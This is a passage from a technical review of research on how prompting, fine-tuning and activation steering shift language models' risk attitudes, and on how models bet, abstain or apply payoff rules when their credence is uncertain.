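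The formula also uses the same exponent for gains and losses and has no term for loss aversion, so an aversion to being attacked in itself would also lower an agent's θ. Okada and colleagues fixed the noise parameter at one value for every agent, even though they suspect that personas made the agents more deterministic than people. Any effect of a persona on how erratic the choices were would therefore have shown up elsewhere, perhaps in θ. The estimate for the risk-seeking persona may also be too low, because the search only allowed values up to 1.5.

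### Reserve prices and newspapers

Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025), in *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy*, told models to be risk-averse or risk-seeking in two business games. In the main game, the model sells an item in a second-price auction and sets a reserve price from 0 to 100, below which it won't sell. If only one bid clears the reserve, the winner pays the reserve instead of the second-highest bid. The researchers ran 40 agents per model (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet), each for 60 rounds.

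The instruction to be risk-seeking raised reserve prices. With the instruction to be risk-averse, they were close to those without any instruction. Feng and colleagues take this to mean that models are conservative by default, and the size of the default prices gives this some support. With a single bidder, the reserve price is a take-it-or-leave-it offer. If the chance that the bidder values the item below r is (r/100)^(1/3), as in one of the two distributions in the experiment, a seller with power utility should set

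r = 100·(3ρ/(1 + 3ρ))³.

A risk-neutral seller would therefore set a reserve price of about 42, which in auction theory doesn't depend on the number of bidders. GPT-4o asked for an average of 2 when there was one bidder, and the Claude models for about 15. Those prices correspond to exponents of about 0.12 and 0.38, and the other distribution would imply even lower ones.

Taken literally, an exponent of 0.12 would make GPT-4o value a 60% chance of $100 at little more than $1. Hartley and colleagues did not find this when they asked it about such gambles. GPT-4o is more likely to have misjudged the auction, perhaps by aiming for a sale and setting a low reserve to get one. With one bidder, a low reserve means selling the item for very little. If "risk-averse" suggests the strategy the model already follows, the instruction won't change its behavior, whatever its utility function.

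The second game supports this explanation. The model orders newspapers before it knows the demand, which is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 300. If a paper costs $1 and sells for $4, a risk-neutral vendor should order 225. Without instructions, the models ordered close to the optimal number. In this game, the risk-averse instruction lowered their orders and the risk-seeking one raised them, as theory predicts. The same kind of instruction can therefore change a model's choices in a task where it starts near neutrality and have almost no effect where it starts out cautious, so an experimenter can't assume that an instruction calibrated on one task will produce the same shift on the other. Neither game included an instruction to be risk-neutral. In the auction, such an instruction would have had to raise reserve prices considerably to make the models risk-neutral.

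### Age, gender and field of study

Feng and colleagues also gave every agent a demographic profile (age, gender, race and field of study) copied from a real participant in earlier experiments. The 40 profiles made little visible difference. Reserve prices had a standard deviation of 8 to 12 for the three models, compared with 23 for the human participants, and this includes variation between rounds. Repeating the whole experiment gave almost identical prices, with correlations above 0.99.

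This evidence is indirect, because the researchers didn't run the same agent with different ages or genders, and each profile came with its own series of bids. Still, if a profile strongly affected a model's attitude to risk, the 40 agents should have differed more. Earlier work points to larger effects. Ross, Kim and Lo had models play people of different ages, and Hartley and colleagues interpret those experiments as evidence that personas affect risk-taking. Feng and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Jia and colleagues in which demographic details often made models' risk preferences inconsistent.

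How the prompt uses the description may explain some of this. Answering as a senior citizen requires some assumption about how senior citizens gamble. But when the profile is followed by a long set of rules and the task is to maximize profit, a model can do the task without using the profile.

### Taking on an attitude or playing a character

A personality prompt can change more than the trait it names. When Hartley and colleagues varied GPT-4o's conscientiousness and gave it a personality questionnaire, its neuroticism score also changed strongly, although the prompt hadn't mentioned neuroticism. A persona meant to change only the model's attitude to risk could likewise change its opinions about E. GPT-4o might give a lower price for the ticket on E when it plays a "distrustful" person because such a person doubts what others say, even if its utility function is linear.

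Direct instructions such as the seven levels carry fewer of these associations, but their wording can also invite role-play. For example, the level +2 prompt begins by describing the model as "an evaluation model with a strong preference" for certainty. Like the rational-investor sentence of Bini and colleagues, it combines an identity with a way of choosing. It is similarly unclear what the model takes the wording of Wang, Li and Chen's aggressive and cautious prompts to imply.

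An agent with a given persona can also choose differently when it has a partner. After playing alone, the agents in Okada and colleagues' study played in pairs, and the average of their two choices became the shared location. Alone, agents with risk-averse personas averaged 3.11 and those with risk-seeking personas averaged 7.18, so the midpoint was 5.15. When paired with each other, they chose 5.67 on average. Across all pairs, the more cautious agent moved further towards its partner than the bolder one did. In the researchers' best-fitting model, such shifts come from the weight agents put on their partner's preferences, while each agent's exponent stays the same. An exponent fitted to an agent playing alone therefore wouldn't predict its bets when it has a partner.

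The foraging game could help separate risk attitude from belief. Researchers could show agents with different personas the same history of attacks and ask each one how likely an attack is at location 6. If the cautious personas reported a higher chance, at least part of their caution would come from their stated beliefs about the predator, and a fitted θ would overstate their curvature. If all the personas reported the same chance but still foraged in different places, the case for a change in attitude would be stronger, provided the agents act on the chances they report.

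## Training and activation steering compared with prompting

The "neutral" persona in the foraging game left Llama 3.3 with an exponent of 0.70, and the level 0 instruction failed to bring several models to a neutral score. The prompts may have been poorly worded, or the models may be unable to make risk-neutral choices however clear the request. To find out which, researchers can train a model on choices that follow a given utility function, or alter its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. If either method makes the model's choices risk-neutral, then its size and design do not prevent such choices.

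### Personas and a questionnaire

Wang and colleagues tried both prompts and training on six open models with seven or eight billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards. They began with a 13-item questionnaire from financial planning. Each answer earns one to four points, with more for riskier answers. Totals start at 13, with 18 or less indicating low risk tolerance and 33 or more indicating high. In some runs the model was given an aggressive persona, such as a venture capitalist who isn't afraid to lose everything, or a cautious one, such as a retiree who can't afford any loss. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 22.72 with no persona, 44.60 with the aggressive personas and 15.92 with the cautious ones.

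Wang and colleagues describe the models without a persona as risk-neutral because their scores were about average, but average risk tolerance is not risk neutrality. One item offers a choice of $1,000 in cash, a 50% chance of $5,000, a 25% chance of $10,000 or a 5% chance of $100,000. The last option has the highest expected value, $5,000, and a chooser with power utility takes it whenever ρ is above about 0.77. A risk-neutral model would get the maximum four points on this item, the same as a reckless one.

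A questionnaire score is also weaker evidence than choices between gambles because it adds up points from different questions and can't be converted into an exponent or used to predict the price of a ticket. The personas also nearly reveal the answers, since a model playing a retiree who can't afford losses only has to find the option that sounds safe.

### Worked examples and training

In a stricter test, Wang and colleagues generated pairs of gambles and used a target utility function to determine the right choice in each. They put up to 40 of these solved examples in the prompt, told the model to follow the examples' attitude to risk, and tested it on new pairs. Adding examples did not improve the model's agreement with the target function, and neither did other prompting strategies.

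This is harder than following an instruction, because the model had to work out the shape of a curve from examples and apply it to new gambles in at most 50 tokens of output. An experimenter who wants risk neutrality can state the rule. The failure therefore shows that these models are bad at inferring a utility function from examples, but they might still follow one stated in the prompt.

Training on the same kind of data worked much better. Direct preference optimization was the more successful method. It presents the right and wrong answers to each question and adjusts the model's weights to make the right one more likely relative to the wrong one. The table shows how often the two instruction-tuned models agreed with each target on new pairs after this training. The second column gives the price a chooser with the target function would pay for a 60% chance of $100 if only the payoff counted.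 The last column gives the target function's own agreement, which is below 100% because the researchers built some randomness into the choices.

| Target utility function | Price of a 60% chance of $100 | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Target itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | $0 | 92.2% | 88.6% | 94.3% |
| Power, ρ = 0.29 | $17 | 92.8% | 94.0% | 96.8% |
| Power, ρ = 6 | $92 | 98.3% | 97.8% | 99.9% |
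| Exponential, weak curvature | just under $60 | 92.1% | 96.4% | 98.7% |
| Exponential, strong curvature | $50 | 90.9% | 87.2% | 98.6% |
| Prospect theory, measured from $500 | $60 | 92.6% | 88.9% | 94.7% |

None of the six targets is linear. The weakly curved exponential comes closest, but under it a 60% chance of $1,000 is worth about $551 instead of $600. The prospect theory target matches expected value for the $100 ticket only because both payoffs are far below its reference point. Under that target, the $1,000 gamble is worth about $449.

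A model can reach high agreement without learning the exact curve. When one gamble has a much higher expected value, most utility functions rank it higher. When the expected values are equal, a risk-averse model only has to pick the gamble whose payoffs are less spread out. Pairs with equal expected values can't be used to teach or test risk neutrality. With four gambles to choose from instead of two, the same two models agreed with their targets between 72.7% and 86.5% of the time, still far above the 25% expected from guessing.

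Wang and colleagues then gave the trained models the questionnaire again, without personas. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 28.14 after training towards ρ = 6 and 22.46 after training towards logarithmic utility. Training towards a utility function under which the ticket is worth $92 raised the score by only about 5 points, compared with about 22 for the aggressive personas.

Wang and colleagues conclude that training is the most stable and effective way to change a model's attitude to risk. They judged training by how well trained models follow a target in choices between gambles, but measured the effect of the personas with the questionnaire. A fairer comparison would give the same gambles to a trained model, a model with a persona and a model told to maximize expected value, and fit an exponent to each set of choices.

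### Training a model to be almost risk-neutral

Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct towards near-perfect risk neutrality. Before training, the model had a β of about 0.009 in their portfolio task. For each pair of portfolios, they calculated how strongly a chooser with the target β should prefer one to the other, and adjusted the model's weights until its scores for the letters A and B differed by about that much. They trained two versions, with target β values of 0.0001 and 0.0045.

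On portfolios that were not in the training data, the fitted values were 0.000087 and 0.004560. The untrained model would swap the earlier portfolio, with an expected return of 10% and a standard deviation of 30%, for one with a standard deviation of 10% and a return of only about 2%. To make the same swap, the version trained towards 0.0045 would require a return of 6.1%, and the nearly risk-neutral version 9.9%. Buchanan and Foster say that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but by their own standard errors the estimates miss the targets by roughly 4 and 3.5 standard errors, respectively, though these differences are too small to matter in practice.

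A small model that answers with a single letter can therefore behave as if its utility function were almost linear. But the portfolio task makes this easy, because the prompt states each expected return, so the model never has to multiply a probability by a payoff. Buchanan and Foster leave open whether the trained preference extends beyond portfolios. They also didn't test an untrained model instructed to maximize expected return, so their experiment doesn't show that training was necessary.

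Getting β right was not enough to make the choices reliable. An earlier training run also brought β to about 0.0001, but when the two portfolios were identical, the model still favored one letter over the other, on average by 70 to 30. Adding a clearly worse third portfolio also changed its preference between the other two. Buchanan and Foster fixed much of this by penalizing both faults during training.

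They also had to choose how decisive the model should be. In the final version, the model picks the better portfolio about 73% of the time when its utility is one unit higher, which for a risk-neutral chooser equals one percentage point of return. A setting four times as decisive would raise this to 98%, but at that setting the worse third portfolio affected the model's choices much more. This trade-off matters because an experimenter looking for the price at which a model switches needs it to be both decisive and unaffected by irrelevant options.

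### Adding a direction to the model's activations

Training changes a model's weights, and the change lasts unless the researcher can remove it. In activation steering, the researcher leaves the weights unchanged and adds a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the activations at one of the model's layers while it processes a prompt. The difficult part is finding a vector that affects the model's attitude to risk.

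Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, looked for a steering vector for risk preferences in Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They had the model choose 3,000 times between two gambles, each with some chance of $0, $50 and $100. After each choice, they kept the gamble the model had picked and replaced the other with a random one. Gambles the model prefers stay in the sequence longer, so the time spent on each kind of gamble gives an estimate of how strongly the model prefers it. They then asked the model to rate the appeal of each gamble in one word and recorded its activations. Finally, they fitted a regression to predict the preference estimates from the activations and used its coefficients as the steering vector.

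They tested the vector on an 80% chance of $4,000 against a certain $3,000, a 5% chance of $100 against a certain $5, and the same two choices with losses. Adding the vector made the model more likely to gamble, and subtracting it made the model less likely to. The researchers plot the size of these shifts but don't give the numbers. A vector based on the model's stated certainty equivalents also shifted its choices. A third vector, the difference between the activations for words such as "danger" and words such as "safety", had little effect. In this model, the activations associated with words about risk therefore seem largely separate from those that affect its gambling. This might help explain why describing an attitude to risk doesn't always produce the matching choices.

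The successful vector reflects more than utility curvature, though. It predicts how strongly the model prefers a gamble, which presumably depends on the expected value as well as the spread of payoffs, so adding it might make any gamble look better. Zhu and colleagues also found that neither expected utility nor prospect theory described the model's original preferences well, so there was no clear utility exponent to set to 1. They didn't try adjusting the vector's strength until the model valued gambles with stated odds at their expected value, but an experimenter could.

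With Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a smaller model, the vectors had almost no effect on choices, because it already took the riskier option every time.

### Whether judged risk changes too

Anyone who infers a model's credence after changing its attitude to risk has to assume that the change didn't affect the credence. There is some reason to doubt this for both training and activation steering.

Wang and colleagues gave a second questionnaire to Qwen2.5-7B, a model without instruction tuning, and to versions of it trained towards logarithmic utility, ρ = 0.29 and ρ = 6. The questionnaire lists 30 activities, such as betting a day's income at the horse races. The model rates, from 1 to 7, how likely it would be to do each one and how risky each one is. The version trained towards ρ = 6 was the most willing to take financial risks and also rated the activities as least risky. It had been trained only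 on choices between gambles with stated odds, never on judging whether something was risky.

The steering vectors also changed judgments of risk. Zhu and colleagues had Gemma rate 150 real-world activities from 1 to 7, and the ratings shifted when they added or subtracted the vectors. When the model completed sentences such as "I think cheating on an exam", it used mild phrases such as "a minor offense" more often if it was steered towards risk seeking. Steering changed even the smaller Gemma model's ratings, although it hardly changed that model's choices.

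However, people who call an activity risky may mean that harm is likely, that the harm would be serious, or that they dislike the uncertainty. A model that came to care less about losses could therefore give lower risk ratings without changing its estimate of the chance of any outcome. Training on bold choices may also have taught the model to speak more lightly of danger in general. The result from Wang and colleagues comes from a single base model and appears only in a graph. To test for a change in belief, researchers would have to ask the original and trained models for probabilities, such as the chance of losing a bet at the races.

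The experiments with Gemma suggest that steering may be able to change choices alone. The vector from the sequence of choices affected gambling most at layer 39 and risk ratings most at layer 8. If steering at layer 39 left the model's reported probabilities unchanged, it would be a better tool for measuring credence than a persona that changes both choices and reported probabilities.

### Fear, curvature and probability weighting

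A model's willingness to gamble also changes with interventions that don't mention risk. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) induced emotions in Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, by describing the emotion in the prompt or by adding a steering vector for it. The model chose between a guaranteed sum and a stated chance of winning a prize. Without an induced emotion, it switched from one option to the other almost exactly where their expected values were equal, with a utility exponent close to 1 and almost no probability weighting.

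A prompt describing fear made the model refuse nearly every gamble, and one describing anger made it accept gambles worth less than the certain sum. Steering vectors had milder effects, and the fear vector lowered the utility exponent gradually as its strength increased. Tak and colleagues describe the prompted model as thinking about emotion and the steered model as thinking emotionally. In their illustration, the prompted model works out that it should gamble, then declines because the user wants it to show fear. If that is typical, a fear prompt makes the model act out a role without changing how it values money.

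Fear appeared to change both the utility exponent and the probability weighting. But it is difficult to separate the two with the formula that Tak and colleagues used for the weights:

w(p) = exp(−β·(−ln p)^α).

Here α and β are parameters of the weighting function, and this β has nothing to do with Buchanan and Foster's. At the certainty equivalent, S^ρ = w(p)·G^ρ, so

S/G = exp(−(β/ρ)·(−ln p)^α).

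The certainty equivalent depends on β and ρ only through their ratio, so halving ρ has the same effect on it as doubling β, for every probability and prize. With α = 1, for example, a chooser with ρ = 0.5 and β = 1 values a 60% chance of $100 at $36 and a 5% chance at 25 cents, and so does one with ρ = 1 and β = 2. The only other way to distinguish β from ρ is by how erratic the choices become as the prizes grow, which requires the right model of the noise. The reported changes in curvature and weighting could therefore both describe the same reluctance to gamble. The fear prompt poses a further problem, because a model that refuses every gamble has no switching point to fit.

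Since the prompt stated the odds, neither change requires a change in credence. But in a bet on E, an observer could mistake the effect of fear for doubt about E.

### When the credence moves with the curve

Suppose training raises a model's exponent from 0.5 to 1, but also makes it more optimistic, so that its credence in E rises from 0.6 to 0.7. Its price for the $100 ticket on E rises from $36 to $70. The prices of the tickets on E and not-E now add up to $100, and the model prices every gamble with stated odds at its expected value, so it passes both tests of risk neutrality. An observer would correctly infer that the trained model's credence is 0.7, but the original model's prices of $36 and $16 implied a credence of 0.6.

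Experimenters need both prices from before the intervention to notice the difference, as they do with an instruction. They can also compare the probabilities the model reports with the intervention on and off. This is easy with steering and with the form of training Wang and colleagues used, which puts the changes in a small set of additional weights that can be detached.

A model that is risk-neutral when the odds are stated may still avoid bets with unknown odds. Tak and colleagues offered Qwen3-4B a choice between a bet with a known 50% chance of winning and an equivalent bet with an unknown chance. Without any induced emotion, the model strongly preferred the known chance, although it had maximized expected value almost perfectly when all the odds were stated. A prompt describing sadness slightly strengthened this preference, while a sadness vector weakened it, especially at high stakes.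 An observer who assumed the model was still risk-neutral would infer that it put the chance of winning the unknown bet below 50%, even if it considered winning and losing equally likely.

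## Bets on unknown facts under a stated payoff rule

A prompt can state what a right or wrong bet pays without giving the probability of being right. The model must then estimate that probability itself. If it declines the bet, the reason could be low credence, risk aversion or a failure to apply the payoffs. To separate these explanations, researchers have posed the same decision in several ways, or raised the penalty for an error to see whether the model then bets only when its confidence is higher.

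### Sixteen prompts per case

Smolin and Wilder compared several versions of the same decision. They gave nine models, ranging from the small Gemma 3 4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the model reads a patient's profile, and the unknown fact is whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. In the second, it reads part of a game of Werewolf, where some players are secretly werewolves and the others try to identify them. The unknown fact is whether a particular player is a werewolf. In the third, it reads the materials of a social science experiment and forecasts whether one group's average response was higher than the other's.

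Each case comes with 16 prompts. Three ask how likely the event is, one as a number, one on a five-point verbal scale and one as a choice among five ranges. Another asks for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient, without stating a threshold, costs or payoffs. The other twelve ask for the decision in three versions, each at four levels. At one of these levels, the threshold version tells the model to screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 20%, the cost version states that missing a sick patient is four times as costly as screening a healthy one, and the bet version offers a bet that wins four points if the patient has the disease and loses one point otherwise.

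A risk-neutral chooser should switch at a credence of 1/(r + 1), which is 20% for r = 4, in all three versions. The other levels use r = 2, 9 and 19.

### Reading a threshold from the answers

Smolin and Wilder assume that all 16 answers to a case depend on a single number z between 0 and 1. The reported probability varies randomly around z. For each yes-or-no prompt, the log-odds of accepting are a + b × log-odds of z, as described earlier. Smolin and Wilder fit this statistical model to four-fifths of the cases and test its predictions on the rest.

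The fitted threshold is the value of z at which the model accepts half the time, where the log-odds of z equal −a/b. For example, if a bet at four to one had a = 1.39 and b = 2, its fitted threshold would be 33.3%, above the 20% that the payoffs imply. The model would accept the bet about 20% of the time at z = 0.2 and 80% of the time at z = 0.5. With a larger b and the same threshold, it would switch more sharply from rejecting to accepting.

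For the most capable models, a single number per case, z, predicts behavior well. The researchers inferred z from the three likelihood answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. Their predictions put pairs of cases in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding a second hidden number for each case did not detectably improve the predictions.

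A single numerical report contains most of this information. For the best models, predictions from that report alone achieved over 90% of the above-chance performance that the researchers got from using all the other answers. The share was considerably lower for weak models.

The credence a model reports also depends on the reasoning before it. In the experiment described earlier, Smolin and Wilder branched the reasoning of Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. About half of the variation between reports on the same case came from differences in the reasoning. Reports and decisions usually predicted each other better when they followed the same reasoning. A report and a bet from separate conversations can therefore disagree even if each reflects the credence the model had reached in that conversation.

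Smolin and Wilder plot the fitted thresholds for three models. GPT-5.6 Terra's thresholds are closest to the instructed values and largely agree across the three versions. Qwen3 32B follows the instructions less closely, and Gemma 3 4B less closely still. Weaker models often accept only at a higher z when the decision is called a bet.

In another test, the researchers fitted one rule to two versions of the decision and used it to predict answers to the third. This worked well for the most capable models and clearly less well for the others. An observer can therefore predict how the most capable models will bet without having seen them bet before.

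### Why the gap could be risk aversion

The threshold version compares a probability with a number and mentions no gains or losses, so the curvature of a utility function affects only the bet. If a model screens the patient at z = 0.2 when told to use a 20% threshold, but accepts the four-to-one bet only at z = 0.33, the difference could be due to risk aversion that the prompt doesn't address.

Smolin and Wilder leave this question open and don't fit a utility function. The pattern across the four payoffs could help test the explanation. The table shows where a chooser would switch if gains had a utility exponent of 0.5, and where it would switch if utility were linear but a lost point counted twice as much as a gained one.

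| Points won for each point at risk | Risk-neutral | ρ = 0.5 | Loss counts double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33.3% | 41.4% | 50% |
| 4 | 20% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 9 | 10% | 25% | 18.2% |
| 19 | 5% | 18.7% | 9.5% |

At four to one the explanations are indistinguishable. At nineteen to one, curvature nearly quadruples the threshold, while loss aversion nearly doubles it.

The cost version provides another check. Screening can cost at most one unit there, while not screening can cost four, so screening is the safer choice. A model that avoids large losses should start screening at a credence below 20%. If the disutility of a loss grows as its size to the power of 1.5, the threshold falls to 1/(1 + 4^1.5), or about 11%. Such a model would be less willing to accept the bet and more willing to screen. However, a model may take "four times the cost" to mean four times as bad, in which case its attitude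 to risk would not change the threshold.

The gap may also arise because a model trained to be a considerate assistant is reluctant to recommend betting on whether a patient has kidney disease, whatever the payoff and whatever its attitude to risk. Smolin and Wilder's prompts don't include a bet with the same wording and stated odds, which would reveal such a reluctance. They also don't tell the model to be risk-neutral or to maximize expected value, although the thresholds assume risk neutrality, so the experiment can't show whether an instruction would close the gap.

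### A shared scale that could be wrong

Smolin and Wilder's statistical model requires the reported probability to equal z on average. If a language model's reports are all too low in the same way, z will be too low as well. Suppose a language model's credence in a case is 33%, but it always reports half the odds it believes, and so reports 20%. If it also uses the reported number in its decisions, its fitted thresholds will match the instructions perfectly and won't show the bias.

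If the same model decides by its credence instead, its fitted thresholds will be too low. A true threshold of 20% will appear as 11%, and one of 33% as 20%. An observer could tell that something was wrong, but not whether the problem was in the reports or the decisions. The gap between the versions is more reliable, because the same distortion affects both thresholds. In this example, the bet still has the higher threshold, and the odds at that threshold are still twice the odds at the other.

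The fitted thresholds are also uncertain when a model gives the same answer in nearly every case. If a model accepts a nineteen-to-one bet on almost every player in Werewolf, for example, its answers give little information about where it would start to refuse. In a separate analysis of the test cases, Smolin and Wilder excluded 15 of the 351 combinations of model, domain and decision prompt because the model gave one of the two answers in fewer than six cases.

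### Comparing expected values first

Small models make many more errors. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues tested six models with between 2 and 12 billion parameters on 200 cases like the student who might drop out. They described each decision in eight ways, including as a bet, a trade, an insurance purchase and a choice between certain and uncertain payments. Each model reported a probability and a decision in the same answer. When the prompt asked only for these two things, between a quarter and a half of the decisions contradicted the reported probability.

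Another prompt told the model to estimate the probability, work out the payoff from each action, and compare the expected values, which is close to an instruction to be risk-neutral. With this prompt, Gemma 4 12B and the two larger Qwen3.5 models contradicted their reported probabilities in only 5% to 8% of decisions. The three smaller models still did so in 15% to 50% of cases with either this prompt or a worked example.

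A risk-averse model should buy too much insurance and accept too few bets, but these overall error rates combine such errors with simple confusion, so they do not measure risk aversion. The improvement also doesn't show that the larger models came to value outcomes differently, because the prompt had them write down a probability and do arithmetic with it.

Training on written calculations reduced the errors of those three larger models to below 2% for the kinds of description they had seen. When the researchers left a family of descriptions out of training, such as bets and trades, three of the six models did worse on the missing families than they had with the expected-value prompt alone. A model that learns to compare expected values under one kind of description may therefore fail to do so when the same decision is described as a bet.

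Stating the payoffs also changed the probabilities the models reported. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues first asked each model for a probability without mentioning a decision, then compared it with the probability the model gave alongside its decision. Beyond what random variation would explain, the two differed by 16 to 24 percentage points with the plain prompt, and by 10 to 27 points with the expected-value prompt or the worked example. If a model puts the chance of a dropout at 30% before it sees the payoffs and at 50% afterwards, an observer who knows only the first number will attribute the change in its decisions to its attitude to risk.

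*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports a different result for models that could answer a question or abstain. Their stated confidence stayed flat as the penalty for a wrong answer rose, and they continued to answer even when the penalty far exceeded the reward for a correct answer. The two studies used different tasks and models, but their results may also be compatible. Average confidence can stay flat while estimates for individual cases rise and fall, and Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues measured the size of such changes regardless of direction.

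### Told to score as high as possible

Answering an exam question is also a bet when wrong answers are penalized, because the model doesn't know whether its answer is right. In *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) gave six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, four-option multiple-choice questions. The prompt stated the points for a right answer, a wrong answer and a refusal (always zero), and gave the model's goal as "to score as high as possible".

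If a right answer earns G points and a wrong one loses L, answering has an expected score of c·G − (1 − c)·L, where c is the model's credence that its answer is right. The break-even point is c = L/(G + L), which is 8/9, 4/5, 1/5 and 1/9 for the four payoff pairs in the main experiment. Random guessing is right a quarter of the time, so a model that maximizes its expected score should answer every question under the last two pairs, even when it can only guess.

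The table shows average scores on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. A model scores 1 if it answers every question correctly and 0 if it refuses them all.

| Right / wrong | Break-even credence | Payoffs not stated | Payoffs stated | Three separate steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 / −8 | 89% | −3.66 | −3.47 | −1.31 |
| +1 / −4 | 80% | −1.59 | −1.52 | −0.94 |
| +4 / −1 | 20% | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
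| +8 / −1 | 11% | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.36 |

Judging by their scores, the models were right about 48% of the time when they were not told the payoffs and could not refuse. When a wrong answer lost eight points, a model that knew only this average accuracy should have refused every question and scored 0. Telling the models the payoffs and their goal raised their average score only from −3.66 to −3.47. Under the two generous payoff pairs, the models still refused some questions, so stating the payoffs slightly lowered their scores.

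Answering too often when the penalty for errors is large and refusing too often when it is small looks like a decision threshold that moves too little as the penalty changes. A utility function could produce this pattern. If gains and losses both have an exponent of 0.5, the four thresholds become 74%, 67%, 33% and 26%, all closer to 50% than they should be. The wording of the goal may also have contributed, because a model can get the highest possible score only by answering every question correctly, which rules out refusing.

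Neither explanation accounts for an extreme case in which Wu and colleagues gave no points for a right answer and deducted one for a wrong answer. Under this rule, answering can never do better than refusing, however confident the model is and whatever its attitude to risk, yet the models refused only 6% to 42% of the GPQA questions. When the researchers replaced the questions with a pure gamble on one of four options, the same models refused 93% to 99% of the time. They could apply the payoff rule to a gamble, but often failed to do so when they also had a question to answer.

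Splitting the task into three prompts helped. The first asked for an answer, the second for the model's confidence in it, and the third for a decision whether to answer or refuse. With a penalty of eight points for a wrong answer, GPT-4o's score on GPQA rose from −3.21 to −0.05. Listing the same three steps in a single prompt made little difference. Wu and colleagues found that models explicitly calculated expected values much more often with separate prompts. In one response without such a calculation, the model put its confidence at 0.95 but advised against answering because the potential loss was so large. The expected score for answering was 0.95 − 0.05 × 8 = 0.55, so refusing would be justified only if a lost point counted more than about 2.4 times as much as a gained one.

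Two reasoning models from early 2025, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, also did much better with separate prompts. These models are all old now, and Smolin and Wilder's results suggest that recent ones apply stated payoffs more reliably. Even for the old models, the gain from separate prompts isn't evidence about risk attitude, because the third prompt includes the confidence the model just reported. This turns a bet on an unknown fact into a gamble with stated odds.

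### Changing confidence and changing the threshold

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tried to change a model's confidence and its decision threshold separately. They had models answer 1,000 factual questions with four options each, and estimated each model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the options, rescaled to match how often it was right. They then added a fifth option, to abstain.

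In this second phase, the prompt stated no payoffs but warned that it was "better to be safe than sorry". GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. According to the fitted curve, it was equally likely to answer or abstain at about 77% confidence. A risk-neutral chooser would have the same threshold if the penalty for a wrong answer were a little over three times the reward for a right one. A general appeal to caution can therefore act like a penalty, but the prompt doesn't set the size of that penalty.

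To change confidence directly, the researchers used activation steering on Gemma 3 27B. The steering vector was the model's average activations on 25 questions where it strongly preferred an answer to abstaining, minus the average on 25 questions where that preference was weak. Without steering, the model abstained on 28.2% of the test questions. It abstained on 66.5% at the strongest setting towards low confidence and on 7.0% at the strongest setting towards high confidence. As steering raised its confidence, accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59.2% to 53.7%.

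Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence from abstaining to the real options, and 26% to a change in the rule that turns confidence into a decision. This division is less informative than it seems, because they measured confidence in abstaining as the probability the model assigned to the fifth option, and the model chose whichever option had the highest probability. Shifting probability from the fifth option to the others is therefore almost the same as deciding to answer. Steering that only made the model more willing to guess could produce the same result as steering that raised its credence in its answers.

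In the last phase, the researchers instructed GPT-4o to answer only if it was more than T% confident, and varied T from 0 to 100. Abstention rose with T, as it should. From the answers, they estimated the threshold at which a model with confidence C, in percent, would abstain half the time:

T₅₀ = 1.80·C − 97.6.

If a model followed the instruction exactly, its T₅₀ (the threshold at which it abstains half the time) would equal its confidence, C. At 80% confidence, GPT-4o's T₅₀ is only about 46%. The fitted curve implies that GPT-4o abstained about three quarters of the time when its confidence and the instructed threshold were both 80%. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, notes that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of the questions at a threshold of 10%, although even a random guess among four options is right 25% of the time.

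This caution can't come from the curvature of a utility function for points, because the prompt mentioned no points. It weakens the case for treating any gap between a threshold and a bet as risk aversion, since a model can depart from an explicit threshold too. But some of the apparent caution may come from how confidence was measured. The prompt told GPT-4o to rate its confidence silently, while the researchers used the rescaled probabilities from the first phase. If GPT-4o's silent rating was lower than those probabilities, it could have followed the instruction more closely than it appears to under the formula.

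The other models responded differently, with coefficients on C of 1.49 for Qwen 80B, 1.05 for DeepSeek and 0.66 for Gemma 3 27B. With the original wording, Gemma abstained less than 5% of the time at every threshold below 80%, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and chose the one that made it abstain most at a threshold of 100%. An instruction that works for one model may have almost no effect on another until someone rewrites it.

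### When the reward for abstaining makes no difference

Moon tested a payoff rule proposed by Kalai and colleagues. A right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0 and abstaining earns t, so a risk-neutral model should answer when the probability it assigns to its answer being right exceeds t. With a power utility function, x^ρ, the threshold is t^ρ, which also rises with t. A model with fixed beliefs should therefore abstain at least as often when t is higher, whatever its attitude to risk.

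The main test used twelve versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, taken from different stages of training. At t = 0.75, the versions abstained on an average of 20% of the questions. When Moon added a line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", the figure rose to 91%. But raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with this line in the prompt and by 5.5 points without it. Other wording changes at t = 0.75 moved abstention to between 9% and 35%.

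It is doubtful that the 91% reflects a strict threshold or strong risk aversion. It is also doubtful that the models had a credence below 0.5 in almost all of their answers, though their abstaining about 93% of the time even at t = 0.5 would imply this if they were risk-neutral. Moon separately estimated how likely each answer was to be right, using the model's own judgment of the answer and a correction based on the true results. By this estimate, 46% of the answers were more likely right than wrong, and 71% of those were in fact right.

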